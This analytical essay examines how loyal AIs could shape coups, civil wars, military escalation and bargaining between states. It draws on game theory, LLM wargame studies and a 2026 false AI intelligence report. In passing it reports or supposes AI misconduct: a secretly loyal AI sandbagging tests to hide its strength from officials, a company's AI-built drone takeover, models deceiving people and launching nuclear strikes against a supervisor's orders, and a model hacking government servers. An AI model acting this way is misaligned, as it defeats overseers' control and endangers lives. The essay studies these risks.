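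Outside help may also be less available. Walter found that negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms. This may be partly because outsiders prefer to guarantee settlements that already look promising, but Walter also argues that a guarantor needs enough force to punish whichever side cheats. If A leads the world in AI, there may be no country strong enough to punish it.

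### One faction or several

If the general is the only one with loyal AIs, the struggle may end quickly. With a 95% chance of defeat and losses of 10 from fighting, the president does better to flee. The country avoids a civil war, but the general can then rule without needing anyone's cooperation.

If the president, the general and the parliament all have loyal AIs, each can resist the others. Rulers have long tried something similar, called counterbalancing, by setting up presidential guards or militias that report to them separately from the army. In Hamilton College's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says that coups against rulers who do this are less likely to succeed. However, counterbalancing doesn't deter soldiers from attempting coups, and it can even provoke them by causing resentment. It also makes an attempted coup more likely to turn into a civil war.

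Jonathan Powell's *Trading coups for civil war* (2014) likewise finds that African states with more of these rival forces have a significantly higher risk of civil conflict. Rulers may create such forces because their countries are already unstable, so the forces may not cause all of the extra risk. But they plausibly could cause some of it, since a second army gives the losers of a coup something to fight with.

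Powell also argues that leaders who fear coups weaken their own armies. A's president would not need to weaken an army of loyal AIs, because it could be strong enough to fight B without threatening the president. This might make the president more willing to confront B.

A war between AI factions might also last longer than past wars of this type. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others* (Fearon, 2004) finds that civil wars arising from coups tend to be short. Desertion can end a war quickly when one side starts to lose, but loyal AIs would not desert. Their principals might still surrender, particularly if the other side destroyed the factories and data centres their forces depended on.

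### Companies as principals

An AI company has an unusual advantage in such a struggle, because the president and the generals may all be using its AIs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then replaces all its employees. It earns trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the company's chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which disable the country's political and military leaders.

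The employees are an important check early in this story. They could leak the plan or refuse to work on it, as Brecht refused to work for Kapp. After the company has replaced them, the chief executive needs to deceive only the board, the auditors and the government.

The company would still depend on the state for a long time. Its data centres stand on the state's territory and need electricity, and its contracts are worth little unless courts enforce them. The government can also send police to the data centres, and the company has no physical force to use against the government until it has built its robots.

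A government that foresaw the company's growing power would have a strong reason to act early. In the two-period model of preventive war, suppose control of the country is worth 1 now and 4 later, and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. The company has a 2% chance of winning today and would have a 50% chance later. Acting now is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.2 = 4.7 to the government, while waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 = 2.8. So the government acts now, perhaps using only a court order and a few hundred police officers.

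The company can often prevent this by agreeing to accept inspectors or to let officials share control of its most powerful AIs. The government can enforce such promises more easily than countries can enforce a treaty, as long as it remains stronger than the company. The greater danger is a company whose strength the government underestimates. Its leaders might tell a secretly loyal AI to do badly on tests, so that officials saw no reason to intervene until it was too late.

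Country B's government may count the AIs of a private company in country A as part of A's armed forces, because A's government could take them over in a crisis. If the company hacked B's power grid on its own initiative, B might not believe that A's government was uninvolved.

A weak government would not necessarily reassure B either. If A's government cannot control the company, it cannot order the company to attack B, but it also cannot promise that the company won't. A treaty limiting AI would do little for B if A's largest AI company could ignore it. B might also intervene in a power struggle in A to help the losing side, fearing that the winner would turn on B next.

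### Would wider access help?

Forethought recommends sharing powerful AIs among several independent parties so that nobody has an overwhelming advantage. But Seth Herd argues that the spread of AGI adds risk, because every additional principal is another person who might order an attack. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on how far rivals deter one another.

Suppose a lone faction with loyal AIs has a 10% chance of attempting a coup over ten years. An attempt would have an 80% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of starting a civil war. If five factions have similar AIs, an attempt would have a 15% chance of succeeding and a 40% chance of starting a civil war. The table counts only the first attempt.

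| Factions with loyal AIs | Chance that each attempts a coup | Chance of any attempt | Successful coup | Civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| Five, and rivals deter one another | 4% | 18% | 3% | 7% |
| Five, without deterrence | 10% | 41% | 6% | 16% |

In both cases with five factions, wider access makes a successful coup less likely and a civil war more likely. De Bruin's finding that rival forces don't deter coups suggests that the last row may be closer to the truth. But commanders might be more cautious when facing AIs that will certainly fight back than when facing human troops.

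These figures rest on the assumption that access gives each faction its own army, but most of what Davidson and his co-authors propose would not do that. They would share strategic-advice AIs widely, usually with the public. They would give AIs that are good at hacking first to the people who defend critical systems, and would monitor how those people use them. They would not share military AIs widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them. A parliamentary committee that can inspect an army's AIs makes a coup harder without acquiring any weapons.

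They suggest two ways of dividing control of autonomous weapons, which could affect the risk of civil war quite differently. One is to put many officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general needs their cooperation to command a large force. This restores some of the old power to refuse orders, but if the officers split into two camps, each camp has an army. The other is to require several people to approve any order to a large force. A single plotter then cannot use the force, and a divided leadership has no separate armies to fight with.

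The second arrangement therefore seems better at preventing civil war, but it is slower. If B's forces crossed the border, A's forces might have to wait for five officials to approve a response. A president who wanted sole command could cite that delay as a reason to have it, and in a crisis many people in A would probably agree.

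## Faster decisions and escalation

If five officials have to approve A's response to a reported invasion, A loses time, but one of them may notice that the report is false. AIs that speed up decisions can remove that safeguard, and they can also raise the false alarm themselves.

Suppose trucks gather on B's side of the border. A's AI might mistake a harvest convoy for an armoured column. It might identify the trucks correctly but still recommend a bombing raid that A's cabinet doesn't want. Or the two countries' AIs might react to each other so quickly that they exchange fire before either cabinet has met.

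Perfect intent alignment would prevent the unwanted raid, though it would do much less to prevent mistakes and haste. An AI that is trying to do what the cabinet wants will not push the cabinet into something else. So if experiments show that AIs are more warlike than the people they serve, this is evidence that the AIs are badly aligned rather than that loyalty is dangerous.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

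In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a US intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had helped to produce the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees America's commando forces, used intelligence related to the ship's manifest to question a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

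American forces began preparing to intercept the ship. *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (Slashdot, 2026) excerpts CNN's story, in which two sources said armed troops were getting ready to board. One of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

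The whole account comes from four anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, the American military headquarters for the region, had no immediate comment either. The most alarming claim, that the report "almost started a war", is one source's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding by protesting or by seizing an American ship, and either response could have stopped well short of war. There is stronger evidence that a false report set a military operation in motion.

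If the chatbot presented a guess as a fact, a better-aligned one might have prevented this by admitting its doubts. If the chatbot simply made a mistake, even perfect alignment would not have helped, because an AI can try its best to serve an analyst and still misread a manifest. When the analyst asked for a standard report, the AI apparently did just what the analyst wanted, and this made the error more dangerous because, as Schuler notes, the familiar format seems to have made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence.

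More accurate AIs would make fewer such mistakes per ship, but militaries would also use them to check more ships. Suppose an AI examines 10,000 ships, one of which carries nuclear components, and wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. It will raise about ten false alarms and at most one true one. A commander who knows that the AI correctly clears 99.9% of innocent ships may trust each alarm, even though about ten out of eleven are false.

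### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how warlike the language models behind chatbots are. They had five models make military or foreign-policy decisions for invented countries in imaginary crises. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results, all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally turned to extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

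Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the models with national-security experts in a wargame that involved the United States and China and included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' responses.

The problem persisted in later models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, in which AIs deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. The strikes are the clearest alignment failure in these experiments, since the AIs had been told what their supervisor wanted and did the opposite.

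Payne (2026) simulated longer crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the rival could not tell that this was an accident.

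In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a full-scale nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

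In some games, the players knew which turn would be the last, and this changed the results greatly. The table leaves out games that models played against copies of themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned they could safely escalate against it, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

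GPT-5.2's restraint may have been a failure of alignment too. Payne suspects that its training rewarded it for avoiding conflict, though he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. If A's cabinet wanted to hold the province, an AI that let B take it bit by bit would serve the cabinet badly. A government that discovered this might replace the AI with a more aggressive one that was better aligned with the government's wishes.

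### Nearly 400,000 answers

The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers many more situations in less depth. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions. Eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

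Half of the scenarios were crises in which a model had to recommend one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, and each of the other models did so in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in between 8% and 22% of answers depending on the model.

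The two tests measure different things, which may partly explain why these models look far more cautious than Payne's. Payne's players had many turns to escalate to nuclear weapons, and a game counts as nuclear if either side used them even once. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on any turn, regardless of earlier turns, a 15-turn game between two such models would have a 45% chance of at least one nuclear strike. A small risk in each answer can therefore become a large one over a long crisis, and real crises also tend to grow more tense over time.

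Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. DeepSeek did this for 42%. The researchers introduced some of this variation deliberately by using a setting that lets a model's answers differ from run to run.

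Inconsistency matters for alignment. If the advice switches between diplomacy and a nuclear threat while the cabinet's wishes and the facts stay the same, at least one answer probably fails to serve the cabinet, unless the two options are almost equally good. A hurried official who asked only once would not see the other answer.

### Aggression or obedience?

Critics can fairly object that some of these models were only playing the roles they were given, so their recklessness may have been what the experimenter asked for. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. In one game, Claude cited that warning, and its role as the aggressor, to justify threatening a full-scale nuclear attack.

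The same difficulty affects the comparison between countries in Jensen and colleagues' study. The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but in only 10% when they advised the United States. This could be prejudice, but it could also be good advice, because some weaker states rely on early nuclear threats to deter stronger ones. If North Korea's leader wants to make such threats, an intent-aligned AI will help him, and the danger comes from his wishes.

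To tell unwanted aggression from obedience, an experiment has to specify what the principal wants and then check whether the AI goes further. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did this. Payne's models played the leaders themselves, so they had no principal. A more useful test would give the same crisis to an AI serving a cautious cabinet and to one serving a warlike cabinet. If both AIs recommended an attack, the cautious cabinet would have reason to doubt that its AI was aligned. If only the warlike cabinet's AI did, the AIs would be following their principals' wishes, and the threat to neighbouring countries would come from the warlike cabinet's own aims.

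The models' answers also depend on the options they are given. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their questions and let the models reject every listed action, which they did in 19% of the crisis answers. The models' own proposals tended to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Real leaders can also consult allies, send private messages or ask for more information, none of which the multiple-choice test allowed.

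Wording can also make a large difference. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats or strikes 8 percentage points more often. Five of the eight models did not change significantly.

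It is also hard to say how people would have behaved. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Payne compares his models with history, in which no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but he admits that the record is short and that the world may have been lucky. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which puts eight models into a dispute over Greenland, compares their actions with those of governments in territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Unlike the models, though, those governments were risking real lives.

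The fairest comparison is with people playing the same game, as in Lamparth and colleagues' study. Human players are not always cautious either. In Lin-Greenberg's drone wargames, every team that lost an aircrew recommended a military strike.

Real AIs have also done hostile things that nobody ordered. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert writes that an OpenAI model hacked into Australian government servers, and he thinks this shows that hostile acts could happen without any political decision. If one of A's military AIs broke into B's servers, B would have to guess whether A's cabinet had ordered it. Better alignment would remove this cause of war.

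The tests give governments good reason not to assume that a model shares their attitude to risk, but they do not show that an AI that did share it would make war more likely. They also do not cover the kind of mistake behind the Chinese ship incident. In the wargames, the models were told what was happening and asked what to do, whereas in the incident the analyst's chatbot got the facts wrong and people planned the boarding.

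### No time for second thoughts

Fast decisions can turn two sensible policies into a battle. Suppose A has told its air-defence AI to disable any radar that locks on to its aircraft, and B has told its AI to fire on anyone who attacks its radars. One of A's drones strays across the border and B's radar locks on to it. Within a minute, A's AI has disabled the radar and B's AI has fired a missile.

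This would be an unendorsed conflict, meaning a conflict between AIs that their principals would not have approved if they had thought it through when deploying them. An AI that understood A's cabinet well might realise that the cabinet would rather lose a drone than start a war, and stop to ask. But the cabinet may have told the AI not to ask, because B's AI will not wait for the answer. A loyal AI would then follow that instruction, even if the cabinet later regretted giving it.

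A leader can have good reasons to act without checking. Suppose A's AI warns that B is about to attack, and the warning is correct with probability r. If A waits to check and the warning is correct, A loses L more than it would have lost by striking at once. If A strikes at once and the warning is false, A has started a needless war that costs it W. Striking at once is then better for A if

r × L > (1 − r) × W, or r > W/(W + L).

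Let W be 70. If waiting for confirmation would increase A's losses in a real attack by 30, A should strike only if the warning is more than 70% likely to be correct. If B acquires faster weapons and the loss from waiting rises to 210, the threshold falls to 25%. A perfectly loyal AI could then advise the cabinet to strike on a warning that was probably false. B can do the same calculation, so it knows that A might now attack because of a false warning, which gives B a stronger reason to strike first.

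Making A less vulnerable changes this calculation, but improving the AI's loyalty doesn't. If A has missiles on submarines that would survive B's attack, it loses much less by waiting. With a loss of 10, the threshold rises to almost 88%.

Faster decisions also leave less time to find mistakes. If officials have a 30% chance each hour of discovering that a report is false, the error has a 70% chance of going unnoticed for one hour but only about a 1% chance of going unnoticed for 12. Officials seem to have caught the false report about the Chinese ship only just in time. But nobody had to board the ship within minutes. An hour's delay would probably have done the United States little harm, so a rule requiring someone to check the underlying intelligence before boarding would have had little downside.

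Delay does more harm in battle. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that the case for adopting AI quickly is that it speeds up decisions such as which targets to strike. According to Air Force Times, targeting software helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds.

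Humans could still review targets at this pace. If each target took one officer ten minutes to check, seven officers working at any given time could review 1,000 targets in a day. It is less clear whether they would have the right information and the authority to say no. Review becomes much harder when a decision has to follow an enemy's move within seconds, because adding officers does not shorten the ten minutes each check takes.

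Payne's deadline results provide little evidence about what happens when an official has 60 seconds to decide, because the deadlines shortened the games and not the models' thinking. The models still assessed the situation and predicted their rival's move on every turn. A deadline also rewards aggression in a way that real crises seldom do, because a player who is losing on the final turn gains nothing by being patient and its rival has no later turn in which to retaliate. The results do show that a model that is peaceful in one test can be dangerous in another.

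### When better information buys time

AIs could also slow a crisis down. A's intelligence services may receive thousands of reports about the trucks on the border, including one that mentions the harvest. An AI could read them all, which no official can, and might find that report before the cabinet meets. AI might also help leaders foresee how a rival will interpret their moves, as Sarah Kreps hopes. Many moves that one side intends as defensive look to the other like preparations for an attack.

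AI might prevent mistakes like one made in the Iran war. In late February 2026, a missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two central failures: somebody missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and military computer systems did not share information. An AI that searched every relevant database before a strike could have found the note. But the United States was already using AI on a large scale to select targets in that war, so to prevent such a mistake, the military would also have needed to use AI to check them.

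Suppose AI raised officials' chance of finding an error in each hour of checking from 30% to 90%. Two hours of checking would then be about as safe as 12 hours are now. If B could attack within three hours, A would now have enough time to avoid a mistake. But if both countries used the same technology to prepare attacks in ten minutes, A would be worse off than before.

The benefit also depends on whether people keep checking. If an AI catches 80% of false reports and a careful officer catches 80% of the rest, only 4% get through. If the officer checks less carefully because the AI has already looked, and catches just 30% of the rest, 14% get through. That is still better than the 20% a careful officer alone would miss. The gain disappears if the AI that checks a report tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it, because it will approve many of the errors and the officer will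 trust its approval.

Information will not help if the two sides have a real dispute rather than a misunderstanding. If the trucks do carry soldiers, A will learn this sooner with a better AI. A might use the extra time to negotiate or to attack first.

### What the United States and China said in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he spoke after returning from their meeting in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released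 after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, had already said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November agreement, as Bessent described it, goes further because it covers all military decisions that use AI.

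A promise of this kind would be most useful against unwanted aggression. If a person has to approve every attack, an overly aggressive AI can recommend one but cannot launch it. The promise would help less against mistaken information. People were involved at every stage of the Chinese ship incident. An analyst queried the chatbot and sent out its answer, and commanders prepared the boarding. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot misled the military while under direct human supervision. But people also stopped the operation, which a fully automatic system might not have done.

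The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* likewise warns that agreement on human control can distract from the less obvious danger that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Each government could reduce this danger on its own by labeling reports that AI helped write and requiring someone to check the original intelligence before anyone acts on them. According to Schuler, CNN found that the American military had no single standard for verifying information from AI.

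Haste is harder for one country to address alone, because a country that slows its own decisions may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not. The United States and China could agree on a minimum time for human review before certain kinds of attack, but each would find it hard to verify that the other was complying. The United States can count China's missile launchers in satellite images, but those images can't show whether a Chinese officer spent an hour considering an AI's recommendation or approved it in two seconds.

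## Whether loyal AIs can make peace easier

War would hurt both A and B, so there is usually some division of the province that both cabinets would prefer to fighting. An AI trying to give A's cabinet what it wants should look for such a division, and so should B's AI, even if neither values peace for its own sake. Each only has to recognize that its own principal would be better off with a deal.

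A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds that every leader would have superhuman advice. Even an AI that only follows orders should warn its principal when an order will lead to disaster, and failing to do so would be an obvious design flaw. So if a fight to the finish would clearly be ruinous and a cooperative alternative existed, leaders on both sides would hear this from an adviser they had reason to believe.

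Loyal AIs could also find deals that diplomats miss. In an earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 80% and would not take less than 70 out of 100, while B put A's chance at 50% and would not give up more than 60. Suppose the province consists of a mine and a port. A values the mine at 75 and the port at 25, and B values them the other way round. If A takes the mine and B takes the port, each gets 75. A needed 70 and B needed only 40, so they can make a deal even though they still disagree about how likely A is to win.

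But the same loyal AIs will also haggle for the best terms for their principals, which may not be the safest terms. If A's cabinet is willing to risk war for a larger share, its AI will help it take the risk.

### Wars that no principal would endorse

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, distinguish endorsed wars, which the principals would still want after proper reflection, from unendorsed conflicts between AGIs, which they would not, such as the earlier clash over B's radar. A president who takes 6% of the gains from a war and bears 1.5% of the losses might still want it after a month's thought, and a more skilful AI would only help the president win. Clifton and colleagues set such wars aside because preventing them means changing what the principals want.

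Preventive wars don't fit neatly into either group. B's cabinet may think carefully and still decide to attack before A grows stronger, even though both cabinets would have preferred a treaty they could rely on. An AI that made such a treaty possible could prevent the war without changing either side's aims.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the same series, counts a conflict as endorsed only if the principal would have endorsed it when deploying the AI. The timing matters if the AI later changes the principal's mind. Suppose A's AI briefs the ministers daily for a year and unintentionally convinces them that B will never compromise. If they then approve an attack that would have horrified them a year earlier, the attack counts as unendorsed.

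For loyal AIs to fight an unendorsed war, two conditions must hold:

- The AIs lack some skill that cooperation requires, or they misread what their principals want.
- Consulting the principals does not prevent the war.

Even a small misreading of its principal's preferences can lead an AI to risk war. In an earlier example, A could demand 70, which B would certainly accept, or 95, which B had an even chance of accepting. If A's AI believes that the cabinet puts its own losses from war at 10, the larger demand looks slightly better, with an expected value of 72.5 against 70. But if the ministers care more about casualties than they have ever said, and would put their losses at 30, the larger demand is worth only 62.5 to them. The AI has then taken a 50% risk of a war that they would have preferred to avoid by demanding 70.

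An AI may also copy its principal's mistakes. Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that an AI that learns from people's behaviour may not correct for biases that make people more warlike than they want to be. For example, negotiators often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. An AI that learned from A's past diplomats might make the same assumption and never propose trading the mine for the port.

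The AI could often prevent such a war by asking the cabinet one question. But it may be too confident to ask, or have no time, or have nobody to ask because an earlier strike killed the ministers. Asking also won't help if the cabinet made the decisive choice years earlier. Suppose A's cabinet, worried about spies, approves AIs whose inner workings no outsider can examine. If A later needs to prove to B that these AIs won't attack, it will have no way to do so.

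### Tougher agents and premature commitments

A cabinet may not want an agent that shares its preferences, because it may gain by appointing one tougher than itself. Game theorists call this strategic delegation. In Jackson and Morelli's example, peaceful citizens choose a hawk for this reason.

Suppose again that A has a 60% chance of winning and that war would inflict a loss of 10 on each side. Each cabinet can send an AI with its own preferences, or a tough AI that treats war as a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 10. Assume the two AIs settle halfway between the least A's AI will accept and the most B's AI will offer.

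| A's agent | B's agent | Least A's agent accepts | Most B's agent offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 50 | 70 | A gets 60 |
| Tough | Ordinary | 65 | 70 | A gets 67.5 |
| Ordinary | Tough | 50 | 55 | A gets 52.5 |
| Tough | Tough | 65 | 55 | War |

Each cabinet wants to be the only one with a tough AI. If both send one, they fight a war worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and either would have done better by sending an ordinary AI.

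Toughness helps a cabinet only if the other side believes that the cabinet can't overrule its agent. An intent-aligned AI is badly suited to creating that belief, because it keeps checking what its cabinet wants. B can refuse to give up 67.5 and wait for A's ministers to back down. To benefit from toughness, A would have to build an AI that ignored the cabinet's later orders, and that AI would no longer be intent-aligned. A government that keeps its AI answerable throughout the talks therefore gives up a bargaining advantage, but it can still change course if the rival turns out to be equally stubborn.

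Some governments might take the advantage anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. The demands would then total 120%, and neither AI could back down.

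Better technology for making promises doesn't remove this danger. Clifton points out that agents must sometimes commit without knowing what others have committed to, and that making commitments more credible may encourage more threats. An AI could include a fallback in each commitment, so that incompatible commitments led to another round of bargaining instead of a fight. Clifton also suggests a manual telling human overseers which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage in their AIs. A's cabinet might start with a simple rule that no AI may make an irrevocable demand without the cabinet's approval.

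### Programs that read each other

Commitments can also support peace if each side makes its commitment conditional on the other's. Suppose A and B must each decide, once and simultaneously, whether to keep a truce or attack. If both keep it, each gets 3. If both attack, each gets 2. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side gains 1 by attacking, whatever the other does.

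Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how computer programs could escape the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. For example, rivals A and B could both submit this instruction: if the other program is identical to this one, keep the truce; otherwise, attack.

The two texts match, so both programs keep the truce and each country gets 3. If A secretly changes its program to one that attacks, the texts no longer match, so B's program attacks too and A gets 2. If A's altered program keeps the truce, B's program still attacks and A gets only 1. Neither country can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though A and B will never meet again. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the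 others could force on it.

The identical-text test is fragile, because a single extra space in one program would start a war between two peaceful governments. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces it with logical proof, so that programs with different code can also cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, which attacks unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program both find a proof and cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

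Real AIs are far too complicated for proofs of this kind. Language models could instead read each other's programs and roughly predict what they will do, an approach that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats as a practical form of program equilibrium. Even partial knowledge can help. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other. But in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs and found both deceptive and cooperative strategies.

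A's larger problem is knowing which program B is running. Tennenholtz's programs run on a shared computer, so each player knows what the other is running. A and B have no such computer. B could show A a peaceful program and install a different one in its missile launchers, or keep a second army of AIs in a bunker. A's AI could then understand every line of the program it was shown and still be deceived. Program equilibrium therefore replaces the problem of trusting B's promises with that of inspecting B's hardware, which may be easier to solve but requires more than code.

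### Making failed talks less costly

Even perfectly transparent AIs may not agree on which peaceful outcome to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, show how to make disagreement less harmful without settling it beforehand. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to send an army and demand the desert, or to hold back.

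| Choices | Payoffs under ordinary instructions | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each (war) | 1 each (no war) |
| Only one demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
| Both hold back | 1 each | 1 each |

Under the new instructions, neither representative may raise an army. They can still demand the desert, but they must treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, the same as a war. The representatives therefore face a choice with the same structure as before and should make the same decisions. Decisions that would have led to war now lead to a harmless quarrel. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other's, so neither disarms alone.

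A change of this kind is called a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves no side worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game, so nobody has to predict their choices. For example, if each representative demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would follow in one case out of sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The gain would be larger if the risk of war were greater.

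This avoids an obstacle to ordinary deals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to swerve. If each expects to win, neither will agree to toss a coin. They may also pretend to expect victory in order to get better terms. In one version, each player loses 9 in a collision. By promising payments that depend on how they play, the players can reduce this to an average loss of 2 and do at least as well in every other case. However, the scheme maintains that average by having the players actually collide about five times in twelve when both refuse to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also find that payments make safe improvements available in many more randomly generated games.

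For A and B, the most natural version may be a simulated war. They would bargain as they would have anyway, but if the talks failed, they would run a simulation and honour its result. Like drawing lots, this could give each side the same chances it would have in a real war, without the destruction. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though an imperfect one.

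Another version gives an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its principal's real interests. A could build an AI that would concede as much to stop B from running a pointless computer program as to stop B from bombing a dam. B would then have reason to threaten to run the program instead, and if the threat failed, carrying it out would hurt nobody.

Making conflict less destructive also tempts each side to demand more. Suppose A's AI would demand 50% of the province if it expected a real war to follow failed talks, but demands 60% because it expects a simulation. If B has not agreed to the simulation, the larger demand makes a real war more likely. B may also refuse to take part if it thinks agreeing will encourage A to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers rules that would keep an AI's demands the same whether or not its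 rival took part. Under such a rule, B would have to verify what A's AI would have demanded in a situation that never happened, which is much harder than checking what it demands now.

Some safe improvements need less access to the other side's AI. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises, such as a promise to disarm, where the other side can detect a breach afterwards. Such promises would help in disputes where B could respond after catching A cheating, but much less if A's first breach was a successful surprise attack.

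As with drawing lots, the loser of a simulated war might refuse to hand over the province. That is less likely when the simulation is accurate, because the loser then learns something about how a real war might go. But an accurate simulation would need both countries' real military plans, which neither would want the other to see.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

In 1904 Japan could not explain to Russia why it expected to do well in a war, because doing so would have revealed its plan of attack. AIs might be able to avoid this problem. Clifton suggests that two AIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other, and the copies would send back only the information needed for a bargain. For A and B, this might work as follows.

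1. Each government puts a copy of its AI and its military files into a sealed facility.
2. The copies examine the files and estimate who would win.
3. They report one number, such as a 60% chance of victory for A.
4. The facility erases the copies and the files.

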